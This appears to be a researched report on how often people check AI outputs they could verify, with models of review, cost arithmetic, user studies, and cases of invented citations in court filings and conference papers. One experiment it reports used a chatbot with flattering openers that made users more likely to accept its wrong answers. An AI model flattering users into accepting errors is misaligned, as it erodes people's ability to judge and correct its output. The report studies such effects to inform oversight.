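# How often people check the AI outputs they could check

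## What it takes for an AI output to be verified

Verifying an AI output means establishing that it is correct before anyone relies on it. AI systems make mistakes when they write programs, draft legal briefs, produce mathematical proofs and forecast events, but a competent person could often find the mistakes. A programmer can read and run the code, a lawyer can look up the cited case, a mathematician can follow the proof, and anyone can wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Companies, researchers and ordinary users rely on the possibility of such checks when they use unreliable systems. How well this protects them depends on how often someone checks and whether the check is good enough to catch the mistakes.

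### The claim that checking is easy

The consultant John D. Cook (2024) argues in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an unreliable AI is acceptable if checking a solution is far easier than producing one. His main example is factorisation. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically hopeless, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate with the answer, so a phone could confirm a solution that a much larger computer had to search for.

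Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives more everyday examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei adds that people can create this asymmetry by doing work in advance. Reading someone else's code for mistakes is tedious, but a programmer with a good set of tests can run any number of candidate programs against them. From this he derives his "verifier's law", that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If he is right, AI systems will be strongest on the tasks that are easiest to check. However, the law concerns checks that a machine makes during training. Even when a task is easy to score in training, the person who later receives an answer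 may never check it.

The broadest claim that verifying work is easier than producing it comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, as Christiano read him, held that people could not verify the most important things an advanced AI might propose, including contributions to alignment research. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and did not match practical experience of research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He made the remark in a list that he described as mostly stated without argument. Another alignment researcher, Jan Leike, treats "evaluation is easier than generation" as a general principle in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, though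 the example he gives is more qualified. He says people are poor at finding all the bugs in a program, but if a second AI model points to a suspected bug, a person can judge whether it is one much more easily than they could have found it unaided.

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly mistaken. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) argues that researching a random household item in depth, such as a keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, will usually reveal flaws that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. The maker had no reason to fix them because the buyer did not know what to look for. Wentworth expects people who delegate work to AI systems to be in the same position as the buyer. He gives the example of a customer who receives a large C program from a contractor and wants to know that it does what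 they want and has no security holes. Formal verification software is meant to check both, but the customer must first specify what they want in a formal language, which Wentworth thinks is at least as much work as writing the code.

The disagreement involves a class of problems called NP, whose solutions a computer can by definition check quickly. Sudoku and factorisation are in NP, so they can't show that checking is easy in general. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Wentworth holds that most real problems lie outside NP and that many of them, such as "which refrigerator is best for me?", can't be stated exactly.

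Defenders of the claim that checking is easier than making can reasonably answer that someone who asked for a program that stops, and can't tell whether the one they received does, can send it back and ask for a plainer one. They can also answer that noticing a flaw in a keyboard is still less work than building a better keyboard. Defenders who answer this way can keep the claim that checking takes less work than producing, but they have to drop the claim that checking is easy. A reader's comment under Wentworth's post points out a remaining problem, which is that sending back whatever looks doubtful does nothing about outputs that look fine and are wrong.

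Even supporters of the claim that verifying is easier than generating accept that it varies by task. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a novel diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that the difference depends on whether a bounded check exists. A student can substitute a claimed solution back into its equation, but an open-ended modelling problem has no such equation, and checking an answer takes the full competence needed to solve the problem. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research that people delegate to AI agents, adds that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Where a check looks easy, someone has often done part of the work earlier. *Judging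 Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that the research that finds verifying easier compares producing a solution with judging one against a given standard, and writing that standard is itself generation.

Christiano's relative claim is probably true for most of these outputs (code with tests, citations, forecasts with a clear question), but it does not show that the outputs are safe to use. The claim compares the time it takes to check work with the time it takes to do it, and a person with an AI system no longer has to do the work. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours to write a feature and one hour to review it. If an AI system delivers thirty features a day, reviewing them would take thirty hours, even though reviewing each one is still eight times faster than writing it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating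 falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying stays up because it takes human time. They call the region where work is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) gives a reason to expect the gap to persist as AI improves. Better generation lets one person produce many more plausible items, but even with better verification, those items still have to be checked one at a time.

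### Verifiable, checked and verified

People use "verifiable" and "verified" loosely, and the claim that AI outputs can be checked is reassuring largely because people confuse the two. An output is *verifiable* if a competent person could establish its correctness with available means, even if nobody has. It is *checked* once a person or a program has inspected it in some way, and *verified* only when it has passed a check able to catch the errors that matter for its use.

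If a legal brief has twenty citations, all twenty are verifiable, because databases of court decisions exist. A colleague who reads the brief and corrects the punctuation of the citations has checked it, but it counts as verified only when someone has opened each case and confirmed that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. How much checking is enough depends on how the output will be used. A quick trial run may be enough for a script that its author will delete tomorrow, but far too little for the same script in a payment system. A forecast becomes verifiable only after its date has passed, and someone must then resolve it by establishing whether the event happened.

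Catalini and colleagues' "verifiable share" depends on what people can afford to verify. In this report, an output that costs too much to check is still verifiable but goes unverified. This distinction matters because cost is one of the main reasons the verified share differs from the verifiable share.

An output can pass a good tool's check without being verified. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates three parts of any check: the author's claim, the artefact the computer runs (a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation), and the tool's verdict. A proof assistant, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, gives a trustworthy verdict on the artefact but does not test whether the artefact matches the claim. If the formal theorem differs from the one the author claims, the verdict is correct but applies to a different theorem. Similarly,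 a program can pass its tests and still be wrong if the tests are based on a mistaken specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks kinds of evidence by strength. It puts sound formal verifiers at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below them, and human judgment and a model's own opinion near the bottom. According to the survey, an AI system's review of its own work does not guarantee that anything has been checked independently.

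### The chain from a wrong output to a stopped error

A check stops an error only if several steps succeed. The steps are easy to see in a software team's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base that others can review before the team merges them. Suppose an AI system writes a pull request that contains a bug. Somebody has to decide that it needs a review, and then open it. The reviewer has to read the code and think about it, because it's possible to click "approve" without doing either. They also have to notice the bug. Then the team has to fix the bug or drop the change, and teams sometimes merge a change despite a reviewer's objection.

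Four shares describe this. *Coverage*, c, is the share of wrong outputs that a person looks at before use, and takes in both the decision to check and the look itself. *Depth*, h, is the share of those whose substance the person examines. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of examined wrong outputs in which the person notices the error. *Follow-through*, f, is the share of noticed errors that lead to a correction or a changed decision. Each is conditional on the one before, so the share of errors stopped is their product:

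S = c × h × d × f

The four shares can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each share counts only the cases that passed the previous step. But all four must describe the same kind of output and reviewer. For example, an experiment that asks volunteers to find bugs estimates d among people who know they should be looking. Combining that estimate with coverage from a busy company assumes that the company's reviewers look as hard as the volunteers did.

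Let e be the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before any check. Out of all outputs, a share eS is wrong and stopped, and a share e(1 − S) is wrong and gets through; these are the escaped errors. If reviewers reject nothing that is correct, the accepted outputs make up 1 − eS of the total, and the error rate among them is

e(1 − S) / (1 − eS)

In an invented example, 5% of 40,000 outputs are wrong, which is 2,000 outputs. People look at 70% of the wrong outputs (c = 0.7), read half of those properly (h = 0.5), find the errors in half of the ones they read properly (d = 0.5), and act on every error they find (f = 1). None of these rates looks especially bad.

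| Step | Share | Wrong outputs still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | c = 0.7 | 1,400 |
| The look examines the substance | h = 0.5 | 700 |
| The reviewer notices the error | d = 0.5 | 350 |
| The finding changes what happens | f = 1 | 350 |

Reviewers examine the substance of 35% of the wrong outputs and stop 17.5% of all wrong outputs. The other 1,650 are among the 39,650 outputs accepted for use, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 4.2%, or to 4.1% if the team repairs and uses the 350 it stopped. A manager at this company could truthfully report that people look at 70% of the wrong outputs and act on every error they find.

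S is hard to keep high because it is the product of four shares. Halving a 5% error rate requires an S of about 0.51, so each step must succeed about 85% of the time. Even perfect detection in the example (d = 1, with the rest unchanged) would leave 3.3% of accepted outputs wrong. A second reviewer with the same habits would raise the share of errors stopped to 32% at best, and only if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. That is doubtful when both overlook the same sort of thing, and Catalini and colleagues expect it to fail when AI systems verify other AI systems, because their blind spots are correlated.

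Detection deserves a warning of its own. A check of the wrong property has d = 0 for every error outside that property, however often it runs. Suppose that in 40% of a company's faulty programs the fault lies in the specification, and that tests written from that specification catch 90% of the other faulty programs. The figure people will quote for the tests is 90%, and the detection rate across all faulty programs is 54%. (These numbers are invented too.)

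A reviewer's decision does not always take effect, though it is easy to assume that it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends watching whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, and whether a modified action needs a new approval. It also describes gates that "fail open", meaning that they stop enforcing anything when one of their components breaks. When that happens, a reviewer can find the error and reject the change, and the change can still go live.

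### Why averages mislead

All four shares refer to wrong outputs, and nobody knows in advance which those are. An organisation can easily count how many of all its outputs somebody looked at, but that share can be far higher or lower than c. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 outputs are difficult and 40 of those are wrong, while 10 of the 800 routine outputs are wrong. If reviewers look at all the difficult outputs and none of the routine ones, average coverage is 20% and c is 80%. If they do the reverse, perhaps because routine items are short and quick to clear, average coverage is 80% and c is 20%. A policy with a low review rate may therefore be better than one with a high rate. To find c, someone has to identify the errors independently, by planting them or by tracing back from failures that came to light later. Both methods are biased, since planted errors may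 be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and tracing back misses errors that never came to light.

The shares also depend on the AI system's quality. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it warrants. Checking a reliable system less often than an unreliable one may be a good use of time, and it becomes automation bias only when scrutiny falls below what the error rate and the stakes justify. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that credits several AI tools as co-writers, Adam Stein describes how people stop checking a system that is right most of the time and so miss its remaining errors. His opening example is an office worker who asks an AI assistant about a contract clause, skims the confident answer and sends an email based on it, despite an on-screen notice to verify the answer with a professional.

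Automation bias can lower the share at every step up to detection. People look less often, skim when they do, and give a fluent answer the benefit of the doubt when something seems odd. Stein thinks experts have some protection, since a physician can usually recognise an implausible recommendation, while a user without the background may not know what a good answer looks like and may see no sign that anything has gone wrong.

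The formula shows how much this could matter. If 5% of an AI system's outputs are wrong and checks stop half of the errors, about 2.6% of accepted outputs are wrong. If the system then improves until only 2.5% of its outputs are wrong, and its users are reassured and stop checking altogether, 2.5% of accepted outputs are wrong. The error rate among accepted outputs is almost unchanged, even though the system makes half as many errors.

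## Why people skip checks they could make

A careful person could stop checking an AI system after it improves, because most checks of a good system find nothing, though some people who stop may be careless. Which checks are sensible to skip can be worked out with simple arithmetic, but people's behaviour only partly matches the results.

### When a check pays for itself

Let k be the cost of checking one output, which is mostly the checker's time, and let L be the loss if someone accepts and uses a wrong output. The output is wrong with probability e, and the checker notices the error with probability d. The expected saving is therefore e × d × L, and someone who wants to keep total costs down should check whenever

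e × d × L > k

The rule assumes that depth and follow-through are both 1, and the saving shrinks in proportion if either is lower. The rule also assumes the checker is alert, but attention fades when someone approves one item after another.

In this invented example, a small firm uses an AI system to write price quotes. A wrong quote costs the firm $1,000 on average. Checking a quote costs $20 in employee time and catches half of the errors. If e is the share of quotes that are wrong, a check saves $500 × e on average, which is more than it costs only if e is above 4%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 quotes as the system improves if the firm checks them only when e is above 4%.

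| Error rate (e) | Does the firm check? | Wrong quotes that reach customers | Cost of checks | Total cost, including losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Yes | 30 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 4.2% | Yes | 21 | $20,000 | $41,000 |
| 3.8% | No | 38 | $0 | $38,000 |
| 2.1% | No | 21 | $0 | $21,000 |

When the AI's error rate is just above the threshold for checking, about 2% of all quotes reach customers with errors. Just below it, when the firm stops checking, about 4% do. A slightly more accurate system therefore sends almost twice as many wrong quotes to customers, and its error rate has to fall to about 2.1% before customers are as well protected as they were at 4.2%. The increase is larger when checks catch more errors. If the employee caught 90% of errors, checking would be worth its cost until the error rate fell to 2.2%, but the number of wrong quotes reaching customers would rise about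 tenfold when the firm stopped.

The firm is still right to skip the checks if its figures are correct and it bears all of the losses. Its total cost falls from $41,000 to $38,000, because it saves more on checks than it loses on the extra errors. Skipping checks is also reasonable for a person who asks a chatbot to recommend a film, or who runs a throwaway script that will visibly crash if it is wrong.

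Checking some quotes is often better than checking all or none of them. Suppose 4% of the 1,000 quotes are wrong, but the error rate is 12% for the 200 unusual orders and 2% for the routine ones. Checking everything and checking nothing both cost $40,000. Checking only the unusual orders costs $32,000 and lets 28 errors through. This works only if the employee has some sign of which outputs are risky and acts on it.

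### When skipping is a mistake

The rule gives the wrong result for everyone else when whoever decides whether to check bears only part of the loss. Suppose customers bear $800 of the $1,000 loss. The firm bears only $200, so checking saves it money only when the error rate is above 20%. At an error rate of 10%, each $20 check would prevent $50 in losses on average, but only $10 of that would be the firm's, so the firm would skip the check.

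People can also misjudge L, especially if most errors are cheap and a few are very expensive. An average loss of $1,000 could come from 99 errors that cost $100 each and one that costs $90,100. An employee who has seen only the $100 errors would estimate L at $100, and would think checking worthwhile only if more than 40% of quotes were wrong.

Sharing responsibility can also lead people to skip checks. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 quotes are wrong and three colleagues could each check them, with each finding half of the errors that remain. The first check saves an average of $50 and the second $25, but the third saves only $12.50, which is less than its cost, so only two of them should check. However, each can reasonably believe that they are the unnecessary third person. If all three do, nobody checks, and 100 errors get through instead of 25.

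Finally, people learn the error rate by checking. Someone who never checks has to guess it, and may not notice if an update or a new kind of task raises it. Checking a routine output can therefore have value beyond catching an error in it.

### Who checks, and which answers

If people followed the rule, they would check the answers most likely to be wrong and skip the rest. In an experiment for *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults, recruited online, six multiple-choice questions of fact each, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and the researchers had arranged for three of the answers to be right and three wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a "Web Search" button that opened Google results for the question, or use any other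 source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Participants opened at least one other page for 62% to 64% of the questions they faced. Few were near that average. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites (anything other than chatbots and AI-generated summaries) for all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did for some. Participants opened other pages about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, so they did this for a little over 60% of its wrong answers. The extension did not record whether anyone read the pages.

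Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether participants looked elsewhere. In the study's statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust cut the odds of opening an ordinary website by a factor of about 15. The same rise in how hard participants thought the question was for the chatbot raised the odds by only about half. Once the model accounted for differences between participants, which question they were answering made no difference.

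This partly fits the cost rule, since a person who trusts chatbots puts e low and has less reason to check. A fixed habit can also be sensible if all six questions seem about equally risky. But participants rated some questions as harder for the chatbot than others, and most still checked everything or nothing. Money can't explain why some people always checked, because the researchers offered £0.10 a question, which is worth about 29 seconds at the study's pay rate of £12.50 an hour. They probably checked from habit or because they wanted to do the task well.

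The link with trust is uncertain because the researchers measured trust after the questions. Participants who had looked elsewhere and found the chatbot wrong may have reported less trust for that reason. The sample was also unusual. Most people who began the survey left after the introduction because of the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording their browsing. The search button beside each answer may have prompted more checks than people make at home.

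Participants' own accounts did not match the recordings well. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they checked some answers and not others, 33 said they always checked, and 51 did not mention checking. Some of the 115 may have checked selectively in ways other than opening ordinary websites, such as asking a second chatbot. Still, the gap between 115 and 54 is a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people whether they check AI answers.

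What people already know also affects which answers they check. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers (11 doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers) using AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Each spent half an hour on a task they had already planned to do with an AI system, thinking aloud as they worked. The observers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

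People often checked an output when it conflicted with something they already knew. Researchers who asked for a summary of a familiar paper noticed statements that seemed wrong and went back to the original. When the paper was new to them, they often accepted the summary without checking. One doctoral student reported accepting information outside their expertise if it sounded plausible, though several others said unfamiliar topics needed more care.

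This is an unfortunate way to choose what to check, because newcomers lack the protection that Stein describes, which experts already have. Under the rule, a newcomer faces a higher k and a lower d, and may also underestimate e. Skipping the check may therefore look reasonable in the cases where an error would go unnoticed.

People can also lower their estimate of e on very little evidence. One postdoctoral researcher suspected that a quotation was invented, searched for it in the paper and found its two halves in separate sentences. The researcher accepted it and did not check the next two quotations. A system that gets one quotation in five wrong would still pass a single check four times out of five, so one success is weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

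### What the checks achieved

Checking helps little if it rarely reveals the error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants' accuracy depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. The number of ordinary websites they opened had no detectable relationship with accuracy, either overall or on questions the chatbot got wrong.

People who opened more AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI-generated search summaries, answered more questions correctly. The researchers suggest that checking one AI tool with another can be a useful strategy, but their detailed results give this little support. The relationship was clear when the original chatbot was right, but too small to distinguish from chance when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check is needed. Participants were also no more accurate on the questions for which they opened more AI pages than they usually did. People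 who tend to consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of question.

Other traits mattered more when the chatbot was wrong. People did better if they said they were familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token", or if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. They did worse if they trusted chatbots or felt familiar with the topic. Familiarity with AI terms did not predict whether people checked, so it may have helped them judge what they found.

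Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were also much more likely to reject its answer when it was right. The cost rule leaves this out because it counts only the errors that a check removes. If checking sometimes leads people to replace a right answer with a wrong one, k should include those losses.

Yazan and colleagues think the web searches helped little because participants started from the chatbot's answer and accepted the first source that agreed with it. The choice of questions probably contributed. The researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the wrong option, so someone who searched could easily find support for it. On the biodiversity question, for example, the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela instead of Colombia, and Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries also ranked Venezuela higher.

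For this reason, the experiment probably understates how much a quick search helps with ordinary questions. Its estimate may be more accurate for the errors that chatbots with web access still make. The researchers found that current chatbots could answer most of the questions that had defeated earlier ones, and that the remaining failures came from conflicting sources and from overlooking a question's exact wording. A hurried person is likely to go wrong in these cases too. If d is only 0.1 in the price-quote example, checking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of quotes are wrong. Someone who has found that a search rarely settles anything may have good reason to stop searching, even if errors are common.

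The experiment also tested whether a friendly manner makes people less careful. Half of the participants saw a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They checked about as often as the others, but their odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong were roughly twice as high. This is weak evidence, because the result was barely statistically significant, the researchers tested many relationships, and accuracy on those questions was not detectably lower.

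### Checks that take seconds

If people skipped checks mainly to save time or effort, they would rarely skip one that takes a few seconds. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied people's use of AI on short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents. Adding up the prices would show them that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

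In the first of their three experiments, 359 people each worked on seven such puzzles in a laboratory. The researchers let 238 of them consult an assistant based on ChatGPT and gave the other 121 no AI. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants typed in their own final answers.

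People who had the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Without AI, participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The figure of 79.8% overstates how much reasoning people gave up, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Those who chose to consult the assistant may also have been the ones who were struggling, since people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted it less.

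The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned both access to the assistant and its errors. The 31.5% includes puzzles on which people did not consult the assistant. If access made no difference on those puzzles, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the ones where people did consult it. Many people who would have found the right answer on their own therefore accepted a wrong one they could have checked in seconds.

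People with the assistant were also more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback on individual puzzles, so they could have assumed that the assistant was as reliable as they expected ChatGPT to be. A person who thinks the chance of an error is near zero has no reason to spend even a few seconds on a check.

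In the second experiment, the researchers put people under time pressure, which makes checking more of a burden. In the third, they paid people for correct answers, which raises L, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, which helps them learn e. Shaw and Nave report that payment and feedback may partly reduce the uncritical adoption of wrong answers, as one would expect from the rule. But wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy under every condition they tested.

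The third experiment is the hardest to explain as people simply deciding that checking wasn't worth the time and effort, because participants had money at stake and could learn that the assistant was unreliable. They may still not have worked out how often it erred, and some puzzles may have been too hard for them to check. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with its errors, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The paper does not claim that deferring to an AI system is always irrational, since a person may do well to defer to one that is more accurate than they are. Invented citations would be another way to test whether people skip checks to save time and effort, because looking up a citation is also quick.

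### What people check in ordinary use

Laboratory tasks have low stakes, and the researchers choose the questions. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) instead covers ordinary use of Claude, its AI system. Anthropic sampled 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, leaving out greetings and other trivial exchanges, and used a Claude model to mark which of 11 behaviours that it associates with skilled use appeared in each. Users checked facts and claims that matter in 8.7% of conversations, the lowest rate of the 11. They questioned the system's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%.

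All three were rarer in the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an artefact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. These users gave more instructions but examined the result less.

| Behaviour | With an artefact | Without an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Refines the work over several messages | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
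| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

A difference of 3.7 percentage points in fact-checking is too large to be chance in samples of this size. Shorter exchanges don't explain it either, because conversations with artefacts involved more refining. In the sample as a whole, people who refined their work over several messages were more likely to question the reasoning (17.9% against 3.2%) and to point out missing context (22.8% against 5.7%), so one might have expected more scrutiny in conversations with artefacts.

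Anthropic offers three possible explanations, but the data can't distinguish between them. Users may see no need to question an output that looks finished. This is the only one of the three that would be a clear mistake, because an AI system can give a wrong document the same tidy layout as a right one. Facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone is designing the look of an app, so errors would do less harm and skipping the check would be reasonable. Or users may be testing the output elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, in which case they haven't skipped the check.

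The 8.7% figure is a share of all conversations, not of wrong outputs, and it leaves out any check that users made in their heads or in another window, so it does not estimate coverage. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants messaged the chatbot on fewer than a quarter of the occasions when they faced a question but opened other pages on more than 60%, which shows how much a chat log can miss. Anthropic also notes that its sample probably leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI. The index is better evidence that scrutiny within a conversation varies by kind of task than it is of how often people check.

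Visani Scozzi and colleagues got more direct evidence on stakes by observing 16 researchers, whom they could ask why they had let something pass. The researchers weighed the effort of a check against the value of the information, much as the cost rule describes. Six of them noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model and moved on, because "it amounts to the same thing". The same person did check where a paper's data came from, since that was the purpose of the task. Follow-through in the chain was therefore below 1, which is appropriate for trivial errors.

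Checking was also more work than it needed to be. Some links led to missing or unrelated pages, and some references did not exist. Answers often began by paraphrasing the question and listed papers with suitable titles, so users had to open a paper to see that it was irrelevant. Some users searched a paper for the AI system's wording of a claim, which failed when the system had rephrased it. None of the people who used Gemini used its built-in double-check function. These obstacles are easier to change than people's habits.

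The study is small, and thinking aloud reveals only deliberate choices. The researchers note that they could not see most quick decisions not to verify, so the observations probably make people look more calculating than they are. Being watched may also have made the participants more careful.

Six of the researchers said they put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or other work. This is partly sensible, because most of what people read while exploring a topic never gets used, and an error that nobody uses does no harm. The paper raises the concern that for new researchers the later moment "may never come". By the time someone starts writing, they may also have forgotten which notes they checked, and may have chosen their next steps based on unchecked ones.

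## Invented citations in court filings and papers

AI systems sometimes cite court cases or scientific papers that do not exist. Anyone can check such a citation by looking up its title in a search engine or a free database, which usually takes about a minute. If people skip this check, the time it takes is unlikely to be the reason.

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so a one-minute search costs $5. If courts notice one fake case in ten and the lawyer then pays $5,000, the fine in the best-known ruling, the cost rule makes the search worthwhile whenever more than 1% of the citations are fake. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models produce 375,440 references in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% of the references were fake, depending on the model. Newer systems seem to do far better, but anyone who took references from the tested models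 had good reason to look up every one.

### Court filings

The main record of fake citations in court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It lists decisions from around the world in which the court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

The list held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had grown to 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

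New cases may now be arriving more slowly. Charlotin counts 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and he largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. But he also seems to learn of many decisions late. The 712 cases he had listed by the end of 2025 and the 1,390 from 2026 so far add up to 2,102. His total is about 230 higher, probably because he has since found that many older decisions, which would be about a quarter of all his cases from before 2026. If he has so far missed the same share of third-quarter cases, the real number was about 500, and there may have been no fall.

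People representing themselves account for 60% of the US cases, according to an analysis of Charlotin's data by the company LawDistrict, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Some of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, or where to look one up. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so their filings are a better test of whether people check the outputs they could check.

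### Who could have caught the error

The $5,000 fine comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline that a federal court in New York handled in 2023. According to Charlotin's summary, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. Neither of the two lawyers the judge later punished had made sure the cases were real.

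Opposing counsel and the court then questioned the citations. The lawyers at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the lawyers and their firm, and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The lawyers could have caught the error most easily, but it was caught only after the filing reached opposing counsel, who had a reason to check.

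*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a 2026 Louisiana case in which a law clerk read the first draft of a motion and caught fabricated quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge, Jerry Edwards Jr, then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

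The clerk had examined the draft's substance and noticed an error, but the correction was itself an AI output that nobody checked. Something similar may have happened in a case that Mike Masnick reported in June 2026, in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more.

Opposing counsel can't always be relied on to catch invented citations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) describes a 2025 Mississippi case in which both sides cited cases that did not exist, and the judge cancelled the trial.

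### Scientific papers

Several experts usually read a scientific paper before a conference or journal publishes it. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, at least three reviewers read each submission. The conference's board said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag fake references (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 of the conference's accepted papers and published a list of 100 fake references. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, or about 1.1% of those scanned. They used software sold by their company, GPTZero, that flags any reference it can't find online. An employee then checked each flag and excluded misspellings, dead links and other mistakes that a person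 might plausibly make. The company says the software misses only one flawed reference in 100 and that false alarms are more common, but it doesn't give a rate for them. The list is public, so anyone can check the 100 references. The team behind one paper has replied with the real reference that should have appeared.

Some of the 100 invented citations were obvious without a search. One gave its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and others had identification numbers ending in "XXXX". The three to five reviewers of the paper with the "Firstname Lastname" citation probably never read its reference list, or did not think the problem worth raising. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 66 of the 100 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Ansari sorted them alone, so the categories are rough.

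In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of the 94 researchers who gave valid answers admitted to pasting in formatted references without checking them, and 76.7% of those who review papers said they do not inspect references thoroughly. The NeurIPS list covers only accepted papers, so it can't show how many fake references reviewers caught.

Automated searches for fake references produce many false alarms. Xu and colleagues tested 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences, and flagged those whose titles had no close match in academic databases or on the web. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers computing education research. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17% of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced. By İlter's own breakdown, most of those were real papers whose details the software had garbled when extracting them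 from a PDF, and İlter's paper is now titled *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*.

| Audit | References flagged | Fake or invalid | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 | 739 | 29% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 464 | 30 | 6% |
| İlter | 939 | 48 | 5% |

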